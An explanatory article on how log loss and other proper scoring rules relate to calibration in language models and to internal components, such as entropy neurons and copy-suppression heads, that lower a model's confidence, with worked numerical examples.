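# How training loss functions shape the parts of a language model that lower its confidence

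## What is confidence in a language model, and where inside the model can it be lowered?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Its confidence in a prediction is the probability it assigns to that prediction. For example, after "The capital of France is", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 95% is more confident than one that gives it 60%. Researchers have found components inside these models that partly reverse the confidence built up by the rest of the model. It is not yet known why these components form, but one cause may be the loss function, the rule developers use to score a model during training.

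### From scores to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use a great deal, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. At each position in a text the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, so a further step, the softmax function, has to turn the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total, which makes the results sum to one:

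p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. If a toy vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. A gap of 2 between two logits makes one token e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other, whatever the other logits in the vocabulary are.

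In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that actually came next. The usual score is log loss, also called cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln p(the token that came next)

With the toy logits, the loss is 0.14 if A comes next, 2.14 if B does and 4.14 if C does. An optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to reduce the loss.

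The probability of the top token is one measure of confidence. Another is how far the whole distribution is concentrated or spread out, and for that the standard quantity is entropy:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. The toy distribution has an entropy of 0.44, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.10.

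### Calibration

High confidence is appropriate in a model that is usually right. Whether confidence is justified depends on calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often the outcomes occur. In an example from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), outcomes that a model gives a probability of 0.3 should occur about 30% of the time. A model is overconfident when its predictions come true less often than its probabilities imply.

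Researchers check this on real data by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
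| 0.8 to 1.0 | 300 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write as

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. It is simply the average gap, weighted by how many predictions fall in each bin. For the table it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.07. This invented model is overconfident by seven percentage points, and most of the trouble sits at the top. For language models, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, apply the same formula to multiple-choice questions: the confidence is the probability of the top-ranked token, and the accuracy is how often that token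 is the right answer.

ECE depends on where the bin edges fall, and an overconfident prediction can cancel an underconfident one in the same bin. A bad model can also have a low ECE. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out that a classifier far from the true probabilities can still be calibrated. For example, a language model that ignored the preceding text and always gave each token its overall frequency in the language would be calibrated but useless.

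### What the model adds up

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most work on their internals uses a description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, producing a running sum called the residual stream.

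Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks add vectors to the stream. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each layer has many heads, and each head adds its own vector independently of the others in that layer. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. They consist of neurons, thousands per layer in all but small models. Each neuron has a fixed output vector and an activation, a number that depends on the input, and it adds the product of the two to the stream. At the top of the model, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that the heads and MLP blocks have added, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

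The model turns this sum into logits in two steps. It first normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard size whatever its original length. LayerNorm, the common version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the output matrix, usually called the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. It is large when the two point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

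Leaving out some learned constants that one can fold into the matrix, the logit of token v is

z_v = (w_v · r) / S = Σ_i (w_v · c_i) / S

where w_v is the token's row, r the final residual stream, S the number by which the normalisation divides, and c_i the vector that component i added. Each term of the sum is one component's direct effect on that token.

### Two ways to lower confidence

The formula has a numerator and a denominator, and a component can lower confidence through either.

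A component of the model can add a vector that points away from one token's row in the unembedding matrix. This lowers that token's logit and leaves the other logits roughly unchanged. Some attention heads do this to tokens that already appear in the text and that earlier layers are about to predict again, which is called copy suppression.

A component can also make S larger while leaving the numerators almost unchanged, by adding a vector at nearly a right angle to every row of the unembedding matrix. This makes the stream longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. Some last-layer neurons, called entropy neurons, work this way. To halve every logit, the added vector would have to be about 1.7 times as long as the rest of the stream (√3, by Pythagoras). Shrinking the whole stream would leave the logits unchanged, because S would shrink in proportion.

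On the toy logits the two operations look like this.

| Change | Logits | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Halve all logits | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Lower A by 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Lower A by 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

Dividing the logits by two, or by any other positive number, preserves the ranking. Subtracting a small amount from A's logit also preserves it, but subtracting 3 makes the model predict B. The second and fourth rows contain the same three probabilities in a different order, so they have the same entropy and can be distinguished only by a measure that tracks individual tokens, such as the ratio of B's probability to C's. Subtracting from A leaves this ratio at 7.4, while halving the logits lowers it to 2.7.

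Engineers have long used the second operation from outside the model. In temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues divide all the logits of a trained network by a single number T, which they fit on held-out data; T = 2 halves the logits. On one image classifier with 110 layers, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing accuracy, since the top prediction stays the same. Such a large improvement from one number suggests that a model could gain a good deal from scaling its logits internally, especially if the scaling varied with the input.

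Halving the logits raises the log loss slightly if A comes next, from 0.14 to 0.41, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if C comes next. Whether halving lowers the average loss depends on how often A actually comes next, and so on whether the model was overconfident to begin with.

### Looking inside: the logit lens and ablation

Researchers find out which components do such things mainly with two tools.

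The logit lens works because the residual stream has the same dimensions at every layer. Applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer gives a full set of probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. Early layers tend to give diffuse or odd predictions, and later ones get closer to the final output. If a token has a probability of 90% under the lens four layers from the end but 70% in the output, something in those last layers has apparently lowered it.

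Lens readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, because training never fitted the middle of the model to the output matrix (*The Latin Substrate*, 2026). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the average probability the lens gives each token with the average in the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the outputs of two models of very different size, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The paper's tuned lens fits a correction for each layer and removes much of the plain lens's bias. A fall in confidence that appears only under the plain lens could therefore be a change in how the model encodes its prediction, rather than suppression. As *PatchLens* (2026) puts it, even an accurate reading shows what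 an activation contains, not what later layers use.

Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a component. Researchers run the model, replace the component's output with something uninformative, let the later layers run on the replacement, and compare the result with a normal run. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated text. If a token's probability rises when an attention head is ablated, the head was lowering that probability.

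The rest of a model can compensate when one part is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of single attention layers in a model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, partly offsetting the change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text, though the repair was partial and varied a lot from one token to the next. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, and an ablation score alone would understate the head's importance.

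Part of that repair involves no other head or neuron. Removing a vector that points along the stream shortens the stream, so S falls and every remaining logit grows. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to this effect. It especially complicates the study of confidence, because removing a component can itself sharpen the distribution. To account for this, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) run each ablation twice in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, once normally and once with S held at its original value. The difference between the runs is the part of the effect that passes through the normalisation, and it can be used to distinguish a component that shrinks all the logits from one that subtracts from a few.

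### Does the loss create dedicated parts?

Log loss depends only on the model's final probabilities, and many different arrangements of weights could produce the same probabilities. A well-calibrated model has no obvious need for a component that specialises in lowering confidence, because the components that raise a token's probability could each raise it a little less.

Yet researchers do find suppression components, meaning heads or neurons whose main measured effect is to lower a favoured token or flatten the distribution. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that models have "dedicated circuitry" for calibrating their confidence. Joshi and colleagues, who followed calibration layer by layer, describe it as spread through the depth of the network. Some suppression may also simply clear space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints in 2021 that some heads and neurons do this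 by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lower the probability of the model's most likely token, and do so less strongly when an ablation has weakened the attention layer promoting it. This would fit clearing space about as well as it fits regulating confidence.

Log loss may have led to these parts because lowering confidence reduces the loss, or they may have formed for some other reason and only happen to reduce the loss. A finished model with a suppressing head looks much the same either way, so telling the two explanations apart takes evidence about how the head formed and what happens under a different loss.

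## What does a proper scoring rule reward, and how does log loss differ from the others?

Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. All strictly proper rules therefore reward a model for lowering confidence that is too high. They differ in how strongly they reward this, especially when the confidence is close to 100%.

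Suppose a token comes next 60% of the time in a certain kind of context, and a model gives it a probability of 0.9. If we group all other tokens into one outcome, the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the model's are 0.9 and 0.1.

### Scores that forecasters cannot game

The idea came out of weather forecasting. Brier (1950) observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who knows the scoring system may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. This leads to hedging, where forecasters predict something other than what they expect. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for probability forecasts that removes the incentive to hedge. For each possible outcome, the score squares the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if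 it did not). It then adds up the squares and averages over all occasions. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for the worst possible one.

In Brier's illustration it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart gets the best (lowest) score, 0.42, by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time. Always saying 0.2 scores 0.44, and always saying "no rain" with certainty scores 0.60. Brier also compared a series of 85 forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so they were badly overconfident.

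The logarithmic score is nearly as old. In his 1951 lecture *Rational Decisions* (reprinted in 1992), the statistician I. J. Good suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and linked it to information theory. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the logarithmic score back at least to the lecture's 1952 printed version.

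To define these terms exactly, let S(p, i) be the loss when the forecast is p, a list of probabilities, and outcome i occurs. If the true probabilities are q, the expected loss is

S(p, q) = Σ_i q_i S(p, i)

The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q, meaning that no forecast p scores better on average than the true distribution q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses this form, in which lower is better, and credits John McCarthy with first stating the condition clearly in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery treat the score as a reward, so their inequality is reversed.

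Some scoring rules look natural but are improper. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of the linear score, where the reward is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For the example token, the expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is 0.52 for an honest forecast of 0.6, 0.58 for the model's forecast of 0.9, and a maximum of 0.60 for complete certainty. Training on the linear score would therefore push a model towards overconfidence.

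A language model makes a different forecast in every context, and the definition extends to this case. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the only way to minimise the expected loss over all contexts is to give the right distribution in each one. (Contexts that never occur do not count.)

### Why log loss is strictly proper

Under log loss, S(p, i) = −ln p_i. The excess loss, meaning the expected loss of forecast p minus that of the truth, is

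S(p, q) − S(q, q) = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. To prove that log loss is strictly proper, one has to show that it is positive unless p = q. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p_i / q_i, and summing over the outcomes that can actually occur, gives

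Σ_i q_i ln(p_i / q_i) ≤ Σ_i q_i (p_i / q_i − 1) = Σ_i p_i − Σ_i q_i ≤ 0

The last step holds because the q_i sum to 1 and the p_i over the same outcomes sum to at most 1. The left-hand side is the excess loss with its sign reversed, so the excess loss is never negative and is zero only if every p_i equals q_i.

For the example token, the expected loss at 0.9 is −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.984 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 0.6 it is 0.673, the entropy of the true distribution and the lowest any forecast can achieve. The model's overconfidence therefore adds 0.311 to its expected loss, or more if the model divides the remaining 0.1 among the other tokens in the wrong proportions.

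Being underconfident by the same amount adds less loss. If the token came next 90% of the time and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the excess loss would be 0.226.

Log loss has two other properties that suit it to text. First, it depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Gneiting and Raftery call such rules local, and cite a 1979 result by José Bernardo that, under certain regularity conditions, log loss is essentially the only proper local rule. Second, the losses on successive tokens can be added together. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.2, the losses are 0.693 and 1.609. Their sum, 2.303, is −ln 0.1, the loss for predicting the pair. The total over a document is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the whole document.

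*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), a paper about teaching people to forecast, lists this additivity as an advantage of the log score. The main drawback it identifies is that a forecaster who is completely certain and wrong receives an infinite loss. The paper speculates that a few enormous losses might make trainees too afraid to give high probabilities. A softmax with finite logits never outputs exactly zero, so a language model's loss stays finite, but it has no upper limit.

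### Brier, spherical and accuracy scores

For two outcomes, the Brier score is usually written (p − y)², where y is 1 if the token came next and 0 if not. This is half the value Brier's own formula gives. Its expected value is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), so the excess loss is the squared error in the probability. The spherical score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to a 1964 paper by Thornton Roby, is a reward equal to the probability of the actual outcome divided by the length of the probability vector, √(Σ_j p_j²). The division makes it proper, unlike the linear score. Accuracy counts a prediction as right if the top-ranked token came next.

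The table gives the excess loss on a token that comes next 60% of the time.

| Rule | Loss when outcome i occurs | Excess at p = 0.9 | Excess at p = 0.99 | Limit as p nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln p_i | 0.311 | 1.175 | none |
| Brier | (p − y)² | 0.090 | 0.152 | 0.160 |
| Spherical | 1 − p_i / √(Σ_j p_j²) | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| Accuracy | 0 if i ranks first, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

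Accuracy is proper because no forecast has higher expected accuracy than the true probabilities, but it is not strictly proper because other forecasts can tie with them. The example token ranks first whether the model gives it 0.6, 0.9 or 0.99, and the model is wrong 40% of the time in each case. Accuracy alone therefore does not penalize this overconfidence.

The proper rules share a geometrical structure, an idea that goes back to McCarthy and to a 1971 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. An honest forecaster's expected loss can be plotted as a curve against the true probability q. For log loss this is the entropy curve, an arch that is zero at both ends and reaches 0.693 in the middle. The height at q of the tangent drawn at p is the expected loss of a forecaster who says p when the truth is q. At p = 0.9 the arch has a height of 0.325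 and a slope of −2.197, so the tangent's height at q = 0.6 is 0.325 + 0.3 × 2.197 = 0.984, the same figure as before.

A tangent to an arch never passes below it, so forecasters can't lower their expected loss by reporting a probability they don't believe. If the arch curves everywhere, each tangent touches it at only one point, and any such misreport raises the expected loss. The arch for the Brier score is q(1 − q). The arch for accuracy has two straight sides, and a tangent to either side runs along its whole length, so every forecast between 0.5 and 1 scores the same.

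### How hard each rule pushes

Training follows the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if a quantity inside the model rose slightly. For confidence, the natural quantity is the token's logit. With two outcomes, the token's probability p rises with its logit at a rate of p(1 − p). That rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a small change in the logit moves the probability much less near certainty.

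The slope of the expected log loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). Multiplying by p(1 − p) to get the slope on the logit cancels the denominator and leaves

log loss: p − q

which is simply the overconfidence. The same formula holds for each token's logit however large the vocabulary is. For the Brier score nothing cancels:

Brier score: 2(p − q) p(1 − p)

For the example token the slopes on the logit are as follows.

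| Model's probability | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 0.999 | 0.399 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

The useful comparison is down each column, because multiplying a rule by a constant changes the size of its slopes but not what it rewards. All the slopes are positive, so training would lower the logit under every one of these rules. But between 0.9 and 0.99, the log loss slope grows by 30%, while the Brier slope falls to a seventh of its value and the spherical slope to a ninth. The Brier slope peaks when the model's probability is about 0.82. Beyond that point, the more overconfident the model becomes, the less strongly training pushes the logit down. Accuracy has zero slope except for a jump at 0.5, where the top-ranked token changes, so gradient training cannot use it.

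A result by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery also present, helps explain the difference. Suppose many people use the forecast to decide whether to act, and each acts if the probability is above their own threshold. A forecast of 0.9 when the truth is 0.6 misleads everyone whose threshold lies between those two numbers. Every proper rule for two outcomes amounts to adding up the resulting losses with some weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives threshold c a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99. The difference between 99% and 99.9% therefore matters under log loss, and this extra weight exactly offsets the flattening of the softmax.

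*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how the missing offset affects training in a simple case, a softmax classifier with one weight vector for each class. Under both log loss and squared loss, the classifier learns the most frequent classes first. Under squared loss, the early and middle phases last longer, and in the final phase the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is training time, compared with 1/t under log loss. The comparison uses data in which the input fully determines the class, so overconfidence cannot arise. The result supports the view that the softmax slows learning under squared loss when probabilities are near 0 or 1, but it does not measure how fast a model would unlearn unjustified confidence.

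The slope determines how much a component can reduce the loss by changing the token's logit. At p = 0.9, a component that lowered the example token's logit by 0.1 would reduce the loss by about 0.03 nats on average in this kind of context. Further suppression would keep reducing the loss until the logit had fallen by 1.79, where the probability reaches 0.6. Past that point the slope changes sign, and more suppression raises the loss. If the token had really come next 97% of the time, the slope at 0.9 would have been −0.07, and the loss would have rewarded a component for raising the logit. So no strictly proper rule rewards low confidence as such.

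### Diminishing returns near certainty

The slope of 0.3 is an average over two cases. When the token comes next, the slope of the log loss with respect to its logit is −(1 − p), or −0.1, which pushes the logit up weakly. When another token comes next, the slope is p, or 0.9, which pushes the logit down strongly. The first case happens 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the average is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.3. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), which trains one network to judge another's messages, derives the first slope in an appendix and notes that it vanishes only as the probability of the right answer approaches 1.

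When a model is already confident, more confidence therefore lowers the loss only slightly if the model is right but raises it a lot if the model is wrong. The table shows how the loss on a single prediction changes when the model raises its probability for a token.

| Change | Log: saved if right | Log: cost if wrong | Brier: saved if right | Brier: cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.095 | 2.303 | 0.0099 | 0.170 |
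| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.303 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |

Under log loss, raising the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the expected loss only if the model is right more than 96% of the time, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 does so only if it is right more than 99.6% of the time. The thresholds for the Brier score are similar, about 94.5% and 99.4%, as expected for two rules with the same optimum. The rules differ more in how much they penalize added confidence when the model is wrong. Under log loss, each tenfold cut in the probability left for everything else adds another 2.303 nats. Under the Brier score, going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about a tenth as much as going from 0.9 to 0.99, because the loss is already close to its maximum of 1.

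The true probabilities get the best expected score under every proper rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose a token comes next 90% of the time, and one model gives it a probability of 0.999 while another gives it 0.75. The first model does better under the Brier score, with an excess loss of 0.010 against 0.023. The second does much better under log loss, with 0.072 against 0.367. Language models are all imperfect and have a limited number of weights, so log loss should favour using some of those weights to avoid extreme overconfidence, even if that makes the model somewhat too cautious elsewhere. This argument is only about incentives, and it would take experiments to show how models trained with other losses behave.

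### Calibration and information

A model can have a high loss because its probabilities are miscalibrated, or because they carry little information about what comes next. Proper scoring rules separate the two. The usual split, which *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) credits to work from the 1970s onwards by Allan Murphy, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, and Jochen Bröcker, is

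expected loss = calibration loss + refinement loss

We compute the calibration and refinement losses by grouping occasions with the same forecast, much as for the ECE, and finding how often each outcome occurred in each group. Calibration loss is the average divergence between the forecasts and these frequencies. Refinement loss is the loss that would remain if the model replaced each forecast with its group's frequencies. For the example token, the calibration loss is 0.311 and the refinement loss is 0.673.

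Refinement loss itself has two sources, which *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) distinguishes for any proper loss. Some of it is uncertainty that nobody could remove given the context. The rest comes from the model treating different contexts alike. Suppose the contexts in which the model says 0.9 are of two equally common kinds, and that the token comes next 90% of the time in one kind and 30% in the other, which averages out at 60%. The full account is then:

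| Part of the expected loss | Log | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration: saying 0.9 when the average is 0.6 | 0.311 | 0.09 |
| Lost information: saying the same thing in both kinds of context | 0.205 | 0.09 |
| Irreducible uncertainty | 0.468 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.984 | 0.33 |

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes another way to divide refinement loss, into the overall uncertainty of the outcome and a sharpness term that measures how informative the forecasts are about it. A model that always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency has no calibration loss and no sharpness, so its loss equals the overall uncertainty.

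Adjusting a model's probabilities after the fact, without looking at the context again, can remove only the part of its loss that comes from miscalibration. In a small example in the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a classifier has a log loss of 1.12, of which 0.29 is calibration loss, so a perfect adjustment would still leave 0.83. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues prove for two outcomes that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its strictly proper loss. This result doesn't establish whether training brings a real network to that point.

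A component inside the model can do more than an outside adjustment because it can read the context. A component that lowered the example token's logit by 1.79 in both kinds of context would remove the miscalibration and reduce the log loss by 0.311 nats. A component that left the token alone where it comes next 90% of the time, and cut its probability to 0.3 in the other contexts, would reduce the log loss by 0.516 nats, and two fifths of that would come from better information. Both would look like suppression, and ablating either would raise the log loss. Researchers therefore need to show which part of the loss a component reduces before they can say that it exists to calibrate the model.

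## Does training on log loss make language models calibrated?

Training on log loss mostly does make base models, which have only been pretrained, calibrated. Their probabilities for next tokens and for short answers to questions tend to be well calibrated. Strict properness alone can't explain this, because it guarantees only that the true probabilities score best, and no trained network reaches them. A network has a limited number of weights, learns from a limited amount of text, and may stop training well short of the best weights available. Predictions that differ from the true probabilities could easily be miscalibrated.

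### How log loss can favour a miscalibrated model

Błasiok and colleagues illustrate the problem with logistic regression, a classifier whose logit is a linear function of its input. In their example, half the cases have label 0 and inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have label 1 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of label 1 therefore rises in two steps, from 0 for inputs below −1 to 0.5 between −1 and 1, and then to 1 for inputs above 1.

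A model with a straight-line logit can only produce a smooth S-shaped probability curve. The curve with the lowest log loss has a slope of about 1.45. Where this model gives a probability of 0.7, the label is 1 only half the time, and where it gives 0.9, the label is always 1. With a slope of zero, the model would give 0.5 everywhere and be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss would be higher because its forecasts would carry no information.

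A simple correction to the fitted model's output, lowering 0.7 to 0.5 and raising 0.9 to 1, would reduce the loss further. Logistic regression can't make that correction because its logit must be a straight line, but a deep network probably could.

### The local-optimality theorem

A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs would lower its strictly proper loss. Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version, which considers only adjustments that a network could plausibly learn. Each adjustment replaces a prediction v with v + η(v), where the correction η is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if two predictions differ by 0.01, their corrections differ by at most 0.01. This rules out abrupt adjustments, such as moving 0.70 to 0.50 while leaving 0.71 unchanged.

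For two outcomes and squared loss, the theorem relates two quantities. Here f is the model's prediction, y is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, and E is the average over all cases.

post-processing gap = E[(y − f)²] − min_η E[(y − f − η(f))²]

smooth calibration error = max_η E[(y − f) η(f)]

The gap is the most that an allowed adjustment could save, with adjusted predictions kept between 0 and 1. The smooth calibration error, for which η must lie between −1 and 1, measures how strongly the model's errors depend on its own predictions. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model and, unlike the ECE, it doesn't jump when a prediction crosses the edge of a bin. The theorem is

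(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The proof is short. Take any allowed η, write β for E[(y − f) η(f)], and adjust the predictions by βη. Expanding the square gives a new loss of

E[(y − f)²] − 2β² + β² E[η(f)²]

Since η² is at most 1, the adjustment lowers the loss by at least β². Clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the loss. Choosing the η that makes β largest gives the left-hand inequality. The same expansion gives the right-hand inequality, because it shows that a correction η lowers the loss by at most 2E[(y − f) η(f)], which is at most twice the smooth calibration error.

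If a model always gives a token a probability of 0.9, but the token comes next 60% of the time, the smooth calibration error is 0.3. The best adjustment subtracts 0.3 from the prediction and lowers the expected squared loss by 0.09, so the two sides of the left-hand inequality are equal.

For log loss, the adjustments apply to logits instead of probabilities, and may be up to 4 in size. The result then implies

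smooth calibration error ≤ √(gap / 2)

If no allowed adjustment could reduce the loss by more than 0.01 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.07. This bound scales with the square root of the possible reduction, so the loss penalises small miscalibrations only weakly. For example, assigning a probability of 0.65 to a token that comes next 60% of the time raises the average loss by about 0.005 nats.

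### Do trained networks meet the condition?

The theorem doesn't show that training produces a locally optimal network. Błasiok and colleagues offer three reasons to expect it:

- If a simple adjustment would noticeably lower the loss on new data, a developer could add a few layers, train again and collect the gain. The best networks should therefore have few such gains left.
- Suppose training minimises the loss plus λ times some measure of the network's complexity, and an adjustment adds at most 1 to that measure. They prove that, for squared loss, the smooth calibration error is then at most √λ, provided the family of networks includes the adjusted versions.
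- Gradient training may find such adjustments by itself, because they are simple changes to a deep network. The paper calls this idea speculative.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole texts, using one adjustable number, s. They multiply the probability of every text that the model rates above some threshold by s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to s is the total probability the model gives those texts minus their actual share of the training distribution. If the model gives them 70% and they make up 65%, lowering s slightly would reduce the loss. The two shares must therefore match at a local minimum, as long as the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

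Being calibrated in this way doesn't make a base model truthful. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model with a small mismatch must still make errors wherever valid statements are hard to tell from plausible false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would model text very poorly.

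### Why older image classifiers were overconfident

The networks that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 were also trained on log loss, and most were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for the 110-layer network before temperature scaling corrected it.

A likely explanation is that training passed over the same 45,000 images hundreds of times. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident. For a training label that the network has memorised, the true frequency q is effectively 1, so the slope of the loss with respect to the label's logit, p − q, stays negative and training keeps pushing the logit up. In one run, the log loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from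 29% to 27%, which means the network's calibration worsened even as its accuracy improved.

Guo and colleagues also found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

Błasiok and colleagues point out that calibration depends on being locally optimal on new data, whereas these classifiers were optimal only on their training data. The success of temperature scaling fits this explanation, since such a simple adjustment would barely have reduced their loss if the networks had been locally optimal on new images.

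Large language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that their training loss stays close to their loss on new text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers cared about the error rate and often kept training after the held-out loss rose. Training on text does not by itself make a network calibrated. One of Guo and colleagues' classifiers, trained on about 9,000 news articles to sort them into 20 categories, had an ECE of 8%.

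### Next-token calibration over the course of training

Ordinary ECE checks only the top-ranked token, but a model that samples its text can pick any token. Checking every token separately takes too much data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Full-ECE* that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared in a test set of 5,000 sentences, and another 41% appeared ten times or fewer.

Their measure sorts the probabilities of all tokens into one shared set of bins, then compares the average probability in each bin with how often those tokens came next. They applied it to copies of Baichuan-2 7B, a Chinese language model, saved at different stages of pretraining. The calibration error fell consistently during pretraining, as one would expect if training gradually leaves less to gain from simple adjustments.

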